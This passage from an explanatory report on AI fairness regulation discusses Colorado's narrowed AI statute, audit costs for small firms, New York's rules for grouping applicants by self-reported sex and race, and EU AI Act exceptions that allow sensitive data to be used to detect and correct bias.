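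Colorado's replacement law concentrates on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Individual rights can help a rejected applicant contest a decision, but the applicant cannot see a fairness gap, which appears only across many decisions. The original duties never took effect, so nobody knows what they would have cost or which problems they would have revealed.

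Cost is a serious objection to any of these schemes, particularly for small organisations. A company with few applicants pays for an audit that may be too imprecise to detect anything. Pooling data through the vendor spreads the cost, and a cheap automatic check, like the one suggested earlier for language models, could indicate when a full audit is worthwhile.

### Collecting sensitive data to check for bias

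New York's audits group applicants by the sex and race they report themselves. The city does not let auditors fill gaps with estimates based on names or addresses, a method Meta uses. This avoids errors in estimated race, but it leaves people who decline to answer out of the ratios. The summary must state how many people are left out. The ratios can still mislead if those people differ from the ones who answer.

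EU data protection law generally prohibits the use of special categories of data, which include ethnicity, health and religion but not sex, age or nationality, unless an exception applies. The AI Act at first gave only providers of high-risk systems an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Because bias can also arise from how an organisation uses a system, the 2026 amendments extended the exception to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, without requiring them to check for bias.

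Under these conditions, an organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These safeguards reduce the risk that records of people's ethnicity will leak or be used to discriminate, but they also make long-term monitoring harder. An outside auditor may be unable to see the individual records, as happened to the journalists in Amsterdam, though for a different legal reason. If a gap reappears two years after a correction, the organisation may no longer have the data to find out why. It can keep anonymous totals, such as the number of correct and incorrect decisions for each group and model version. Those totals are enough to show that a gap has returned, but usually not to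 trace its cause.
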